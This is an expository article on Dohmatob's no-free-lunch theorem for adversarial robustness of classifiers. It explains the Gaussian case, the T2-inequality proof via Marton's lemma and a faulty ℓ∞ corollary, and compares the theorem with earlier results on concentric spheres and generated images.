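# Dohmatob's no-free-lunch theorem for adversarial robustness

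## Adversarial examples and the Gaussian case

Dohmatob's no-free-lunch theorem, a result in machine learning theory, limits how well any classifier can withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Elvis Dohmatob, a researcher at the advertising company Criteo in Paris, posted the proof in October 2018 in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* and published it in June 2019 at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*.

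Suppose the examples of a class follow a distribution in which every set of noticeable probability lies close to almost all of the examples. Then, for any classifier that makes some errors on the class, a small change is enough to turn most of the class's examples into errors. Mathematicians call this property of the distribution concentration of measure, and Dohmatob derives it from a condition on the data known as the T2 inequality.

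Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with drawing wide attention to adversarial examples in 2014. Szegedy's group had found pairs of images that people could not tell apart but classifiers labelled differently. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. The theorem answers the question this raised, which was whether better training would eventually remove the weakness or whether something in the data made it unavoidable.

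### Definitions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The input is a list of p numbers, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in each colour of a digital photograph. The ℓ2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single feature. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 features gives a change of ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size 1, while adding 1 to a single feature gives size 1 by both measures.

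Let k be one class, such as photographs of stop signs. Its class-conditional distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs that belong to it. The error set for k consists of all inputs that the classifier labels as something other than k. Most of that set may be harmless, since it includes every photograph of a cat that is not labelled a stop sign. The error rate, err, is therefore defined as the probability that an unaltered example of class k falls in the error set. The ε-neighbourhood of a set contains every point within distance ε of some member of the set, including the members themselves.

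Take an example x of class k. If an attacker can fool the classifier with a change of size at most ε, the altered input lies in the error set and within ε of x, so x lies in the ε-neighbourhood of the error set. Conversely, if x lies in that neighbourhood, some member of the error set is within ε of x, and an attacker who moves x there has fooled the classifier. The examples that an attacker can fool are therefore exactly those in the ε-neighbourhood of the error set. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that stay correctly classified under every change of size at most ε, which gives

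robust accuracy = 1 − P(ε-neighbourhood of the error set),

where P is probability under the class-conditional distribution. An example that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, because a change of size zero suffices.

This step turns a question about classifiers into a geometric question about how much probability a set gains when it grows by ε in every direction. The question no longer involves the classifier's design or training, or the attacker's skill. Robust accuracy depends only on whether a nearby error exists, even though, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, finding that error may be computationally infeasible.

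### What counts as a successful attack

Write h(x) for the classifier's label, c(x) for the true label and x′ for the altered input. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of success in the literature:

- The prediction changes: h(x′) ≠ h(x). Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, work with this one.
- The prediction differs from the original label: h(x′) ≠ c(x). This is Dohmatob's definition, and the robust accuracy defined above follows it.
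- The prediction differs from the true label of the altered input: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues prefer this one, because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input in front of it.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. People usually assume this about photographs. Without that assumption, the definitions can disagree completely, even for a perfect classifier. Suppose the true label of a number is its sign and the classifier reports the sign. An attacker who moves 0.01 to −0.01 changes the prediction, and the new prediction differs from the original label, so the attack succeeds by Dohmatob's definition. By the definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, no attack on this classifier can succeed, because it labels every number correctly, including −0.01. Experimenters can seldom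 apply that definition because they usually have no labels for altered inputs, a reason given in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019).

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the examples of class k follow a round Gaussian distribution, in which each feature varies independently around its class mean with standard deviation σ, the noise level. If the classifier errs on 1% of these examples, its error set is a region that holds 1% of the class's probability. The region can have any shape, and some shapes make the attacker's task easier than others.

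Among sets with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, the one that stays farthest from the data is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) credits to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975). Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), compare it to fencing a field. Among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the least fence, so it gains the least area when its boundary moves outward by a small step. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area, and the half-space gains the least.

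The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the flat boundary decides whether a point lies in the half-space, and along that coordinate the class is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Since Φ(2.33) = 0.99, a half-space that holds 1% of the class begins 2.33σ from the class mean. Its ε-neighbourhood is another half-space, whose boundary is closer to the mean by ε. The share of examples that remain outside is Φ(2.33 − ε/σ). No other error set of the same probability leaves more outside, so for every classifier with a 1% error rate, and for changes of ℓ2 size up to ε,

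robust accuracy ≤ Φ(2.33 − ε/σ).

For other error rates, Φ⁻¹(1 − err) replaces 2.33. The table gives the limit at several sizes, alongside how far a typical example with 3,072 features lies from the class mean. Small colour images in the CIFAR-10 dataset have this many features.

| ℓ2 size of change | Highest possible robust accuracy | Size relative to a typical distance from the mean (55σ) |
|---|---|---|
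| σ | 91% | 1.8% |
| 2.33σ | 50% | 4.2% |
| 3σ | 25% | 5.4% |
| 5σ | 0.4% | 9.0% |

Error regions of other shapes are easier for an attacker to reach. Suppose the classifier errs only on outliers, the 1% of examples farthest from the class mean. This region is closer to most examples than one might expect, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all examples lie at almost the same distance from the mean. The median example is only about 1.65σ from the region, so an attacker can cause errors on half the class by moving examples that far, compared with 2.33σ for the half-space.

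The limit does not depend on dimension, but the typical distances between examples do. The squared distance of an example from the class mean is a sum of p squared deviations, each of which averages σ², so a typical distance is about σ√p. Two independent examples of the class are even farther apart, about 78σ when p is 3,072. The attacker moves only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, where the class has a spread of σ regardless of the number of features. A change of 2.33σ would be drastic with three features, since a typical example is then about 1.7σ from the mean, but with 3,072 features it is only a twenty-fourth of the typical distance.

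Lowering the error rate improves robustness only slowly. At one error in a million, a change of 4.75σ is still enough to cause errors on half the examples. The inequality gives no limit on robustness when the error rate is exactly zero, but no classifier can achieve that on both of two Gaussian classes, because they overlap everywhere.

Ford and colleagues applied the same inequality to a different Gaussian, the cloud of noisy copies around one image. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies and searched for the error nearest to each copy. Across five neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the larger dataset ImageNet, the median distance was close to the maximum the inequality allows given the network's error rate on noisy images. Real networks can therefore be close to the Gaussian limit when the data are Gaussian by construction. The experiment does not show whether the photographs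 in a class behave like a Gaussian.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Dohmatob's paper opens with an example from *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 70% of the time and −y otherwise. The remaining features are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. For example, there might be 10,000 of these weak features with η = 0.03, in which case the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51% of the time.

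The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a classifier that predicts its sign is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of the average moves to −0.03y and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The shift has ℓ∞ size 0.06 and ℓ2 size 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, and the Gaussian formula gives the same accuracy, Φ(3 − 6), or 0.1%. Within the weak features, this classifier's error set is a half-space, which is the most robust shape possible at its error rate.

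Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ, however it uses the features, has robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against changes of ℓ∞ size 2η or more. At 99% accuracy, for example, robust accuracy is at most about 2.3%.

After the shift, the weak features of an example with label +1 have the same distribution as those of label −1. If its first feature is +1, it is indistinguishable from an unaltered example of label −1 with a misleading first feature. A classifier that answers +1 to such inputs is right about the altered examples but wrong about the unaltered ones. The altered examples make up 70% of their class and the unaltered ones 30% of theirs, so each correct answer under attack comes with at least three sevenths of an error without it. When the first feature is −1, the trade-off is even worse. The same argument applies to label −1 with the signs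 reversed.

A classifier can still be robust by giving up accuracy. One that uses only the first feature is right 70% of the time, and no perturbation of ℓ∞ size below 1 affects it. The Gaussian limit does not apply because the first feature takes only the values −1 and +1, so it lacks the concentration of measure that would make the classifier vulnerable. The error set contains 30% of each class, but its ε-neighbourhood contains no further examples until ε reaches 1.

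Dohmatob presents the general theorem as an extension of the result by Tsipras and colleagues, but accuracy affects the two limits on robustness in opposite ways. A more accurate classifier may be more robust in the Gaussian case because its error set is smaller, but in the example of Tsipras and colleagues it must be less robust because it has to rely on the weak features. The Gaussian argument concerns one class by itself, whereas theirs depends on how the attacker can make one class resemble the other.

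That resemblance also makes it unclear whether the classifier has been "fooled". Tsipras and colleagues call the change small because 0.06 is small compared with the first feature's values of ±1, but it equals the distance between the two class means in each weak feature. The shifted weak features therefore follow the other class's distribution, and for a typical altered input the odds favour the other label by tens of millions to one. The attack succeeds under Dohmatob's definition because the prediction differs from the original label, but the prediction is correct if judged by the altered input's most probable label.

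### The name

The phrase "no free lunch" comes from the first title of a paper by Tsipras and colleagues, who also gave their theorem that name. Dohmatob had already adopted the phrase and added "strong" by the time they published the paper in 2019 as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

Dohmatob's theorem differs from the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. Wolpert compared learning algorithms across all possible problems. He showed that, averaged over every way of labelling the inputs, all algorithms do equally well on inputs absent from their training data, so an algorithm can beat another on some problems only by doing worse on others. Dohmatob's theorem holds for a single problem with a fixed distribution of data, and it doesn't involve learning. It applies to every classifier that makes errors on the class, even one designed with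 exact knowledge of the distribution.

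## The general theorem, its proof and a faulty corollary

The Gaussian argument depends on knowing which error set is hardest to reach. Nobody knows this for most distributions, so Dohmatob's theorem instead assumes that the class-conditional distribution satisfies the T2 inequality. Concentration of measure then follows in a few lines.

### The T2 inequality

The T2 inequality relates two ways of measuring how much one distribution, ν, differs from another, μ.

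The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move. Picture ν as a pile of sand that someone rearranges into the shape of μ. Every plan for doing so moves each grain some distance, and W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance under the best plan:

W₂(ν, μ) = min √E[d(X, X′)²],

where d is distance, X has distribution ν, X′ has distribution μ, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them.

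Relative entropy ignores distance and compares only probabilities. It is the average, over examples drawn from ν, of the logarithm of how much more probable each is under ν than under μ:

kl(ν‖μ) = E[ln(ν(X)/μ(X))].

It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when ν often produces examples that are rare under μ.

A distribution μ satisfies the T2 inequality with noise level σ if every ν with a density relative to μ obeys

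W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 kl(ν‖μ)).

In other words, a small change in the probabilities never requires moving much probability mass very far. Michel Talagrand proved that a standard Gaussian satisfies the inequality with σ = 1 in any number of dimensions, a result set out in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012). No smaller σ works, because shifting a Gaussian by a distance a gives W₂ = a and a relative entropy of a²/2σ², which makes the two sides equal.

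Many distributions fail the condition. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the first feature of label +1 is +1 with probability 70% and −1 otherwise. Changing 70% to 69% moves 1% of the probability a distance of 2, so W₂ is 0.2. The relative entropy is only 0.00024, so the inequality requires σ to be at least 9.2. Moving only 0.01% of the probability raises that minimum to 92, and it grows without bound as the shift shrinks. Any class whose examples form clusters separated by empty space fails for the same reason.

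### Marton's blow-up lemma

Concentration of measure follows from T2 by a blow-up lemma named after the mathematician Katalin Marton. "Blow-up" refers to the growth of a set into its ε-neighbourhood. *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities* (2008) traces the idea of bounding transport distance by relative entropy to Marton's work of 1986 and 1996.

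Let μ be the class-conditional distribution and B the error set, so that μ(B) = err. Let S be the set of points farther than ε from B. These are the examples that no change of size ε can turn into errors, so μ(S) is the robust accuracy, R. If R is zero there is nothing to prove. Otherwise:

1. Restrict μ to B, discarding everything outside the error set and scaling up what remains so that it sums to one. Each remaining example becomes 1/err times as probable as before, so the restricted distribution μ_B has relative entropy ln(1/err).
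2. Restrict μ to S in the same way. The result, μ_S, has relative entropy ln(1/R).
3. Every point of S is more than ε from every point of B. Any plan that rearranges μ_B into μ_S therefore moves every grain more than ε, so W₂(μ_B, μ_S) ≥ ε.
4. By the triangle inequality, a detour through μ cannot shorten the journey, so ε ≤ W₂(μ_B, μ) + W₂(μ, μ_S).
5. The T2 inequality limits both legs of the detour, which gives ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/err)) + σ√(2 ln(1/R)).

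The first term on the right of the last inequality is the critical size, ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/err)). When ε exceeds it, subtracting ε* from both sides, squaring and solving for R gives

robust accuracy ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)²/2σ²).

This is Theorem 2 of Dohmatob's paper. The proof restricts the same distribution to the error set and to the safe set. By the T2 inequality, each restricted distribution is close to the original unless the set has tiny probability. So if the error set has noticeable probability and lies far from the safe set, the safe set must have tiny probability.

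### The limit in numbers

At an error rate of 1%, the critical size is 3.03σ. The table compares the theorem's limit with the exact limit for a round Gaussian.

| ℓ2 size of change | Limit from Theorem 2 | Exact Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 99% (ordinary accuracy) | 25% |
| 4σ | 63% | 4.7% |
| 5σ | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| 6.07σ | 1% | 0.009% |

For Theorem 2 to guarantee that an attacker can fool the classifier on half the examples, the change must reach 4.21σ, whereas 2.33σ is enough for a Gaussian. The theorem's threshold is higher because it applies more generally. Below the critical size, the theorem adds nothing to the obvious fact that robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. At twice the critical size, robust accuracy is at most the error rate.

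The theorem also limits the mean distance from an example to the nearest error. That mean equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The curve is never above 1, so the part up to ε* contributes at most ε*. The part beyond ε* lies under half of a bell curve, and that half has an area of σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. At 1% error, the mean distance is therefore at most 4.29σ.

The printed formula has √(ln(1/err)) where the proof requires √(2 ln(1/err)). The missing factor of √2 would lower the limit to 3.40σ, and when errors are very rare the printed limit can be too low. For a Gaussian class whose errors fill a half-space, with an error rate of one in a hundred million, the printed limit is 5.55σ but the true mean distance to the nearest error is 5.61σ.

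As in the Gaussian case, the critical size grows only slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises it from 3.03σ to 5.26σ. Reaching 6.07σ, double the size at a 1% error rate, would take an error rate of one in a hundred million.

The proof also works when B is only part of the error set, so Dohmatob notes that it extends to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. If a classifier labels 0.1% of stop signs as speed limits, the critical size for forcing that mistake is 3.72σ. The theorem's limit on robustness also holds when the attacker only has to keep the average change below ε, because this attacker can still make any attack that keeps every change below ε.

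### Distributions that satisfy the condition

Dohmatob lists several families of distributions to which the theorem applies:

- **Strongly log-concave densities.** Write the density as e^(−v(x)). The condition holds if v curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction. The paper's abstract mentions log-concave densities in general, but that is too broad. The density proportional to e^(−|x|) is log-concave, yet its tails are too heavy for T2.
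- **Bounded distortions of these densities.** If someone multiplies such a density by a factor that varies by no more than two to one, the noise level at most doubles.
- **Uniform distributions on compact, positively curved manifolds,** such as the surface of a sphere. Stronger curvature gives a smaller σ.
- **Lipschitz images of any distribution that satisfies T2.** If a map never stretches distances by more than a factor L, it turns data with noise level σ into data with noise level at most Lσ.

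For a Gaussian that is wider in some directions than in others, σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction, which can make the theorem uninformative. Suppose that a Gaussian over 3,072 features has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in all the others. The root-mean-square distance of an example from the class mean is then 11.4, but the critical size at 1% error is 30.3. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace most examples with something entirely different. The theorem implies vulnerability to small changes only if σ is small compared with the distances between examples.

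Marton's argument would also work with a weaker condition, T1, which replaces the root-mean-square distance with the average distance. T2 is more useful as the number of features grows. If p independent features each satisfy T1 with the same constant, the general rule for combining them allows the noise level to grow like √p, as fast as the typical distance between examples, whereas with T2 the noise level stays the same. *A characterization of dimension free concentration* shows that a distribution satisfies T2 exactly when any number of independent copies of it, taken together, concentrate as a Gaussian does, with constants that do not depend on the number of copies.

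### The faulty corollary

Theorem 2 measures changes by the distance that appears in the T2 inequality, which for ordinary data is ℓ2 size. Many experiments use ℓ∞ size instead. Dohmatob's Corollary 1 claims that with p features the ℓ∞ critical size is only ε*/√p, and that beyond it

robust accuracy ≤ exp(−p(ε − ε*/√p)²/2σ²).

A simple example shows that this claim is false. If it were true, high-dimensional data would be extremely fragile. With 10,000 features and 1% error, the critical size would be a change of 0.03σ to each feature.

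Let the class be a standard Gaussian with 10,000 features, and suppose the classifier errs exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%. An attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.1 gains nothing from altering the other 9,999, since errors depend only on the first. The attack succeeds only on examples whose first feature exceeds 2.23, so robust accuracy is 98.7%, whereas according to the corollary it should be at most 3 in 100 billion.

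The proof converts incorrectly between the two measures. A change of at most ε to each feature has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√p, so an attacker with an ℓ2 allowance of ε√p can make every change open to an attacker with an ℓ∞ allowance of ε. The proof needs the reverse, that the ℓ∞ attacker can make every change open to the ℓ2 attacker, which is false. In the example, an attacker with the ℓ2 allowance of 10 could change the first feature by 10 and fool the classifier almost every time, but the ℓ∞ attacker can change that feature by only 0.1.

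Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that for a standard Gaussian, the limit on robust accuracy is the same under ℓ∞ changes as under ℓ2 changes. A classifier attains this limit if its errors depend on a single feature in the way just described. One of their test cases is a Gaussian with 784 features, an error rate of 5% and changes of ℓ∞ size 1. The best possible classifier in this case has a robust accuracy of 74%, while the corollary would put the maximum below 10⁻¹⁴¹.

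In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar conclusion for data spread over a cube, in which every feature lies between 0 and 1. Their ℓ∞ guarantee was no stronger than their ℓ2 guarantee, and they reported that some error sets nearly match the ℓ∞ guarantee, so a better proof could not improve it much. If images were spread uniformly over such a cube, their noise level would be at most 0.4, and the valid critical size at 1% error would be 1.21. This exceeds the whole range from black to white, so Theorem 2 would place no useful limit on ℓ∞ robustness. For images with 3,072 features, the corollary would give a critical size of 0.022, or between five and six of the 255 steps of brightness in a digital image. Experimenters routinely test changes of about that size, so the corollary would wrongly imply a severe limit on robustness in their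 tests.

The corollary is partly correct. It covers a family of measures called ℓq, in which the size of a change is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the changes to each feature. The ℓ1 size is the total of all the changes, and ℓ∞ is the limit as q grows. For q between 1 and 2, the stated critical size, ε* × p^(1/q − 1/2), is correct, and the guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. The ℓ1 critical size, for instance, is ε*√p. For q above 2, the general guarantee is the same as for ℓ2, so the critical size stays at ε* however many features there are.

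A reduction by √p does occur for some classifiers. Suppose the classifier in the example errs when the sum of all 10,000 features, divided by 100, exceeds 2.33. The error rate is still 1%, but adding 0.1 to every feature now raises this value by 10, and robust accuracy falls to practically zero. Prescott and colleagues give the general formula for half-spaces. When the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the ℓ2 distance divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 if only one feature has a nonzero weight and √p if all the features have weights of equal size.

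The conference's official page for the paper shows no correction. Dohmatob's slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019), dated nearly four months after the conference, repeat both the corollary and the mean-distance formula without the √2.

### The simulated experiment

Dohmatob tested the corollary's formula on artificial data and found that it fitted. The data were two Gaussian classes modelled on the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. The text gives 1,000 features, but the figure caption gives 10,000. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 200 and 100 units. As the ℓ∞ size of the attack increased, robust accuracy fell slowly at first, then rapidly beyond the predicted critical size. It was below the error rate by twice that size.

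This result is consistent with the corollary being false in general. Every feature in these data is equally informative, so an accurate classifier should give them all roughly equal weight. Its error set is then close to the evenly weighted half-space, for which the reduction by √p does hold. The experiment therefore tested the formula in the case most favourable to it. The formula would fail for a classifier whose errors depended on one feature, but nothing in these data would lead training to produce one.

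### Limits of the theorem

The faulty corollary does not affect Theorem 2, but the theorem's conclusion is narrower than the phrase "no free lunch" suggests. Like the Gaussian limit, it does not apply to a classifier with an error rate of exactly zero. A perfect test score does not establish an error rate of zero, because a classifier that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images could easily have a true error rate of one in 10,000, which gives a critical size of 4.29σ. Still, Dohmatob acknowledges in his slides that the theory "fails for perfect classifiers" and turns to an approach by Bhagoji and colleagues that avoids the problem. Their method pairs examples from two classes that an attacker could move to the same point. No classifier can withstand attack on both members of such a pair, however accurate it is on unaltered data.

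Where classes overlap, the altered input may truly belong to the other class, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. This can also happen at the theorem's critical size. For example, if two equally common round Gaussian classes have means 4.65σ apart, the best possible classifier draws its boundary halfway between the means and misclassifies 1% of each class. If an attacker moves an input from the first class's mean towards the second's by the critical size, 3.03σ, the result is 27 times as likely to come from the second class as from the first. The classifier assigns it to the second class, which is an error under Dohmatob's definition but most likely not under the one Diochnos and colleagues prefer.

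ℓ2 size also doesn't measure how visible a change is. Raising all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 5% of the brightness range gives an ℓ2 size of 2.8. An attacker limited to that size could instead switch seven of the values from zero to full brightness. Visibility also depends on where the change falls. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox in which small changes to every pixel visibly distort the smooth sky, while changes confined to a few pixels are hidden in the grass.

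Dohmatob suggests reconsidering the usual rules for attackers, which may be too lax because they allow any change below a given size and unlimited queries to the classifier. Dohmatob compares this with coding theory, where changing the constraints on a communication channel can raise the maximum rate at which it carries information. Restricting the permitted changes could similarly raise the limit on robust accuracy, because fewer examples would have an error within the attacker's reach. A cap on queries could make nearby errors harder to find, but it would not change the theorem's limit, which depends only on whether those errors exist.

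## Two earlier cases: concentric spheres and generated images

Dohmatob presents several earlier results as special cases of the general theorem, including one about points on a pair of spheres and one about images produced by a neural network. Theorem 2 covers the result about spheres, though with a weaker constant. It covers the result about generated images only in part, because that result applies even to classifiers that make no errors.

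### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space, half spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred on the origin. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on.

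A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by starting from a random point on the inner sphere and moving it in small steps that raised the network's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. After each step they put the point back on the sphere so that its true label stayed the same. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

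A simpler network helps explain how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It labels a point as inner if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes and training determines the α's. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet most of its α's were outside this range. A typical point has its length spread over all 500 axes, so the sum depends on the average α, which was acceptable. Only a point that lies mostly along the wrong axes gets the wrong label, and such points are extremely rare. With 50 million training points, the same network reached a perfect solution.

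Gilmer and colleagues proved that the mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. On a sphere, the error set that stays farthest from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is almost Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so the calculation is nearly the same as for a half-space under a Gaussian. At 1% error in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million would raise it only to 0.23, which is not far above the 0.18 measured for the network with no observed errors.

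They also compared the limit with 60 trained networks. The networks had three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At various stages of training, the researchers estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and the mean distance from a point to the nearest error from 100 searches. The distances were always close to the limit for the observed error rate. Some were slightly above it, because the estimates are noisy and a search can miss the nearest error. These networks could therefore have become much more robust only by making fewer errors, since placing the same errors elsewhere would have helped little.

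### The same limit from curvature

Theorem 2 gives the same dependence on dimension without identifying the best error set. For a uniform distribution on a positively curved surface, the noise level σ is at most 1/√R, where R is the surface's smallest Ricci curvature. The Ricci curvature in a given direction is the sum of the surface's curvatures in mutually perpendicular planes that contain that direction. For any direction on the unit sphere in 500-dimensional space, there are 498 such planes, each with curvature 1, so σ is at most 1/√498, or about 0.045.

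At 1% error, the theorem implies that the mean distance to the nearest error is at most 4.29σ, or about 0.19. Dohmatob derives this bound for distances along the sphere, but it also holds for ℓ2 distance, since a straight line between two points is shorter than a path along the surface. The bound has the same 1/√n scaling as that of Gilmer and colleagues but is nearly twice as large. Dohmatob calls the theorem a strict generalization of the earlier result. It does cover a wider range of distributions, but the earlier bound is stronger for the spheres.

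### A perfect and robust classifier

Robust classifiers exist for this task despite both limits. One such classifier measures a point's length and labels it inner if the length is below 1.15. This rule makes no errors, and it withstands every change of ℓ2 size below 0.15, because both spheres lie exactly 0.15 from the threshold. It also withstands changes of any size that keep a point on its sphere. But if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, an attacker who may move points by 0.15 along the sphere can reduce its robust accuracy to about 15% or less.

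The theorem does not apply to the length rule because it exempts classifiers with an error rate of zero. Ordinary training may not preserve a zero error rate. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could again find errors. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss, so the loss can fall even as the network gets worse on a few rare points.

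The limit that Bhagoji and colleagues derive from pairs of examples takes effect when an attacker can move points by 0.15, because x on the inner sphere and 1.3x on the outer sphere can then both be moved to 1.15x. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derived limits that depend on the geometry of the classes and do not require any ordinary errors. The abstract contrasts them with existing work, in which vulnerability follows from a nonzero error rate. That description of existing work fits the sphere theorem and Theorem 2, but not the result on generated images.

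### Generated images

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent standard Gaussian variables, called latent variables. Many image-generating neural networks work this way. They also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, g is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor L.

Let qᵢ be the share of images to which the classifier gives label i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − qᵢ). Theorem 1 of their paper states that a change of size at most ε can alter the prediction on at least

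Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ε/L) − Φ(aᵢ)]

of all images. To prove it, they look at the latent vectors whose images receive some label other than i. This set has probability 1 − qᵢ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, its neighbourhood of radius ε/L has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + ε/L), so the difference is a lower bound on the share of images that have label i and lie within reach of another label. Adding up these shares over all labels gives the theorem.

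If no label covers more than half the images, a change of size ε is enough to alter the prediction on at least 1 − √(π/2) exp(−ε²/2L²) of them, whatever the classifier. At ε = 2L, this fraction is 83%. The full formula gives 95% for two equally common labels and over 99% for ten. Whether 2L is small depends on the number of latent variables, d. If the images are scaled to have the same average norm (Euclidean length) as the latent vectors, that norm is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of the norm when d is 100 but only 2% when d is 10,000.

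In this theorem, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce. Allowing other images can only reduce the distance needed to change the label, and it reduces it by at most half if the classifier gives every input the label of the nearest generated image. If an attacker moves a generated image by r and the label changes, the new label comes from a generated image at most r from the altered input, since the original is itself a generated image at that distance. That image is therefore at most 2r from the original.

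Fawzi and colleagues also found that a single change can fool two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, and no label comes too close to covering half the images, a change of 2L alters both predictions on at least 81% of images.

### Measured robustness

To compare the limit with real classifiers, they trained generators with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table gives the size of change, as a fraction of the typical image norm, that is enough to alter the prediction on a quarter of images. The adversarially trained network learned from images altered to fool it.

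| Data and classifier | Error rate | Theoretical limit | Measured, any change | Measured, altered image also generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.033 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16% | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0083 |

The limit is about 26 times the value measured for ResNet-101 and 50 times the value measured for the adversarially trained network. Better classifiers may be able to close part of this gap. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network ten times as robust to arbitrary changes, although its error rate rose from 3.9% to 16%.

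The limit itself is probably also too high. It relies on what Fawzi and colleagues consider a conservative estimate of how much the generator stretches distances. When they measured changes to the latent variables instead, which doesn't require this estimate, the limit on SVHN was 0.016, only 2.4 times the value of 0.0066 for ResNet-101.

### Why this result needs no errors

Fawzi and colleagues count any change of prediction as a success, so the attacker has to reach the region with any other label. Even a classifier that never errs has to use several labels, so this region has substantial probability under the distribution of all images. In Theorem 2, the attacker has to reach the error set of one class, which may have zero probability under that class's distribution.

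The two results also make different assumptions about the data. Fawzi and colleagues assume one smooth generator for all the classes, whereas Dohmatob allows a separate generator for each class. Separate generators can place the classes far apart, with no data between them. Fawzi and colleagues note that a model with a different generator for each class can count as non-smooth, in which case their theorem may give no useful limit. Conversely, a single smooth generator does not guarantee that each class satisfies the T2 inequality, because the latent vectors of one class might form two separate clusters.

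Dohmatob therefore only partly generalizes the result. Marton's lemma extends the geometric step from Gaussian latent variables to every distribution that satisfies T2, but Theorem 2 does not reproduce the conclusion about perfect classifiers. Dohmatob claims in the introduction to generalize the earlier result "to some extent", but in the abstract lists it among those that follow immediately as "very particular cases".

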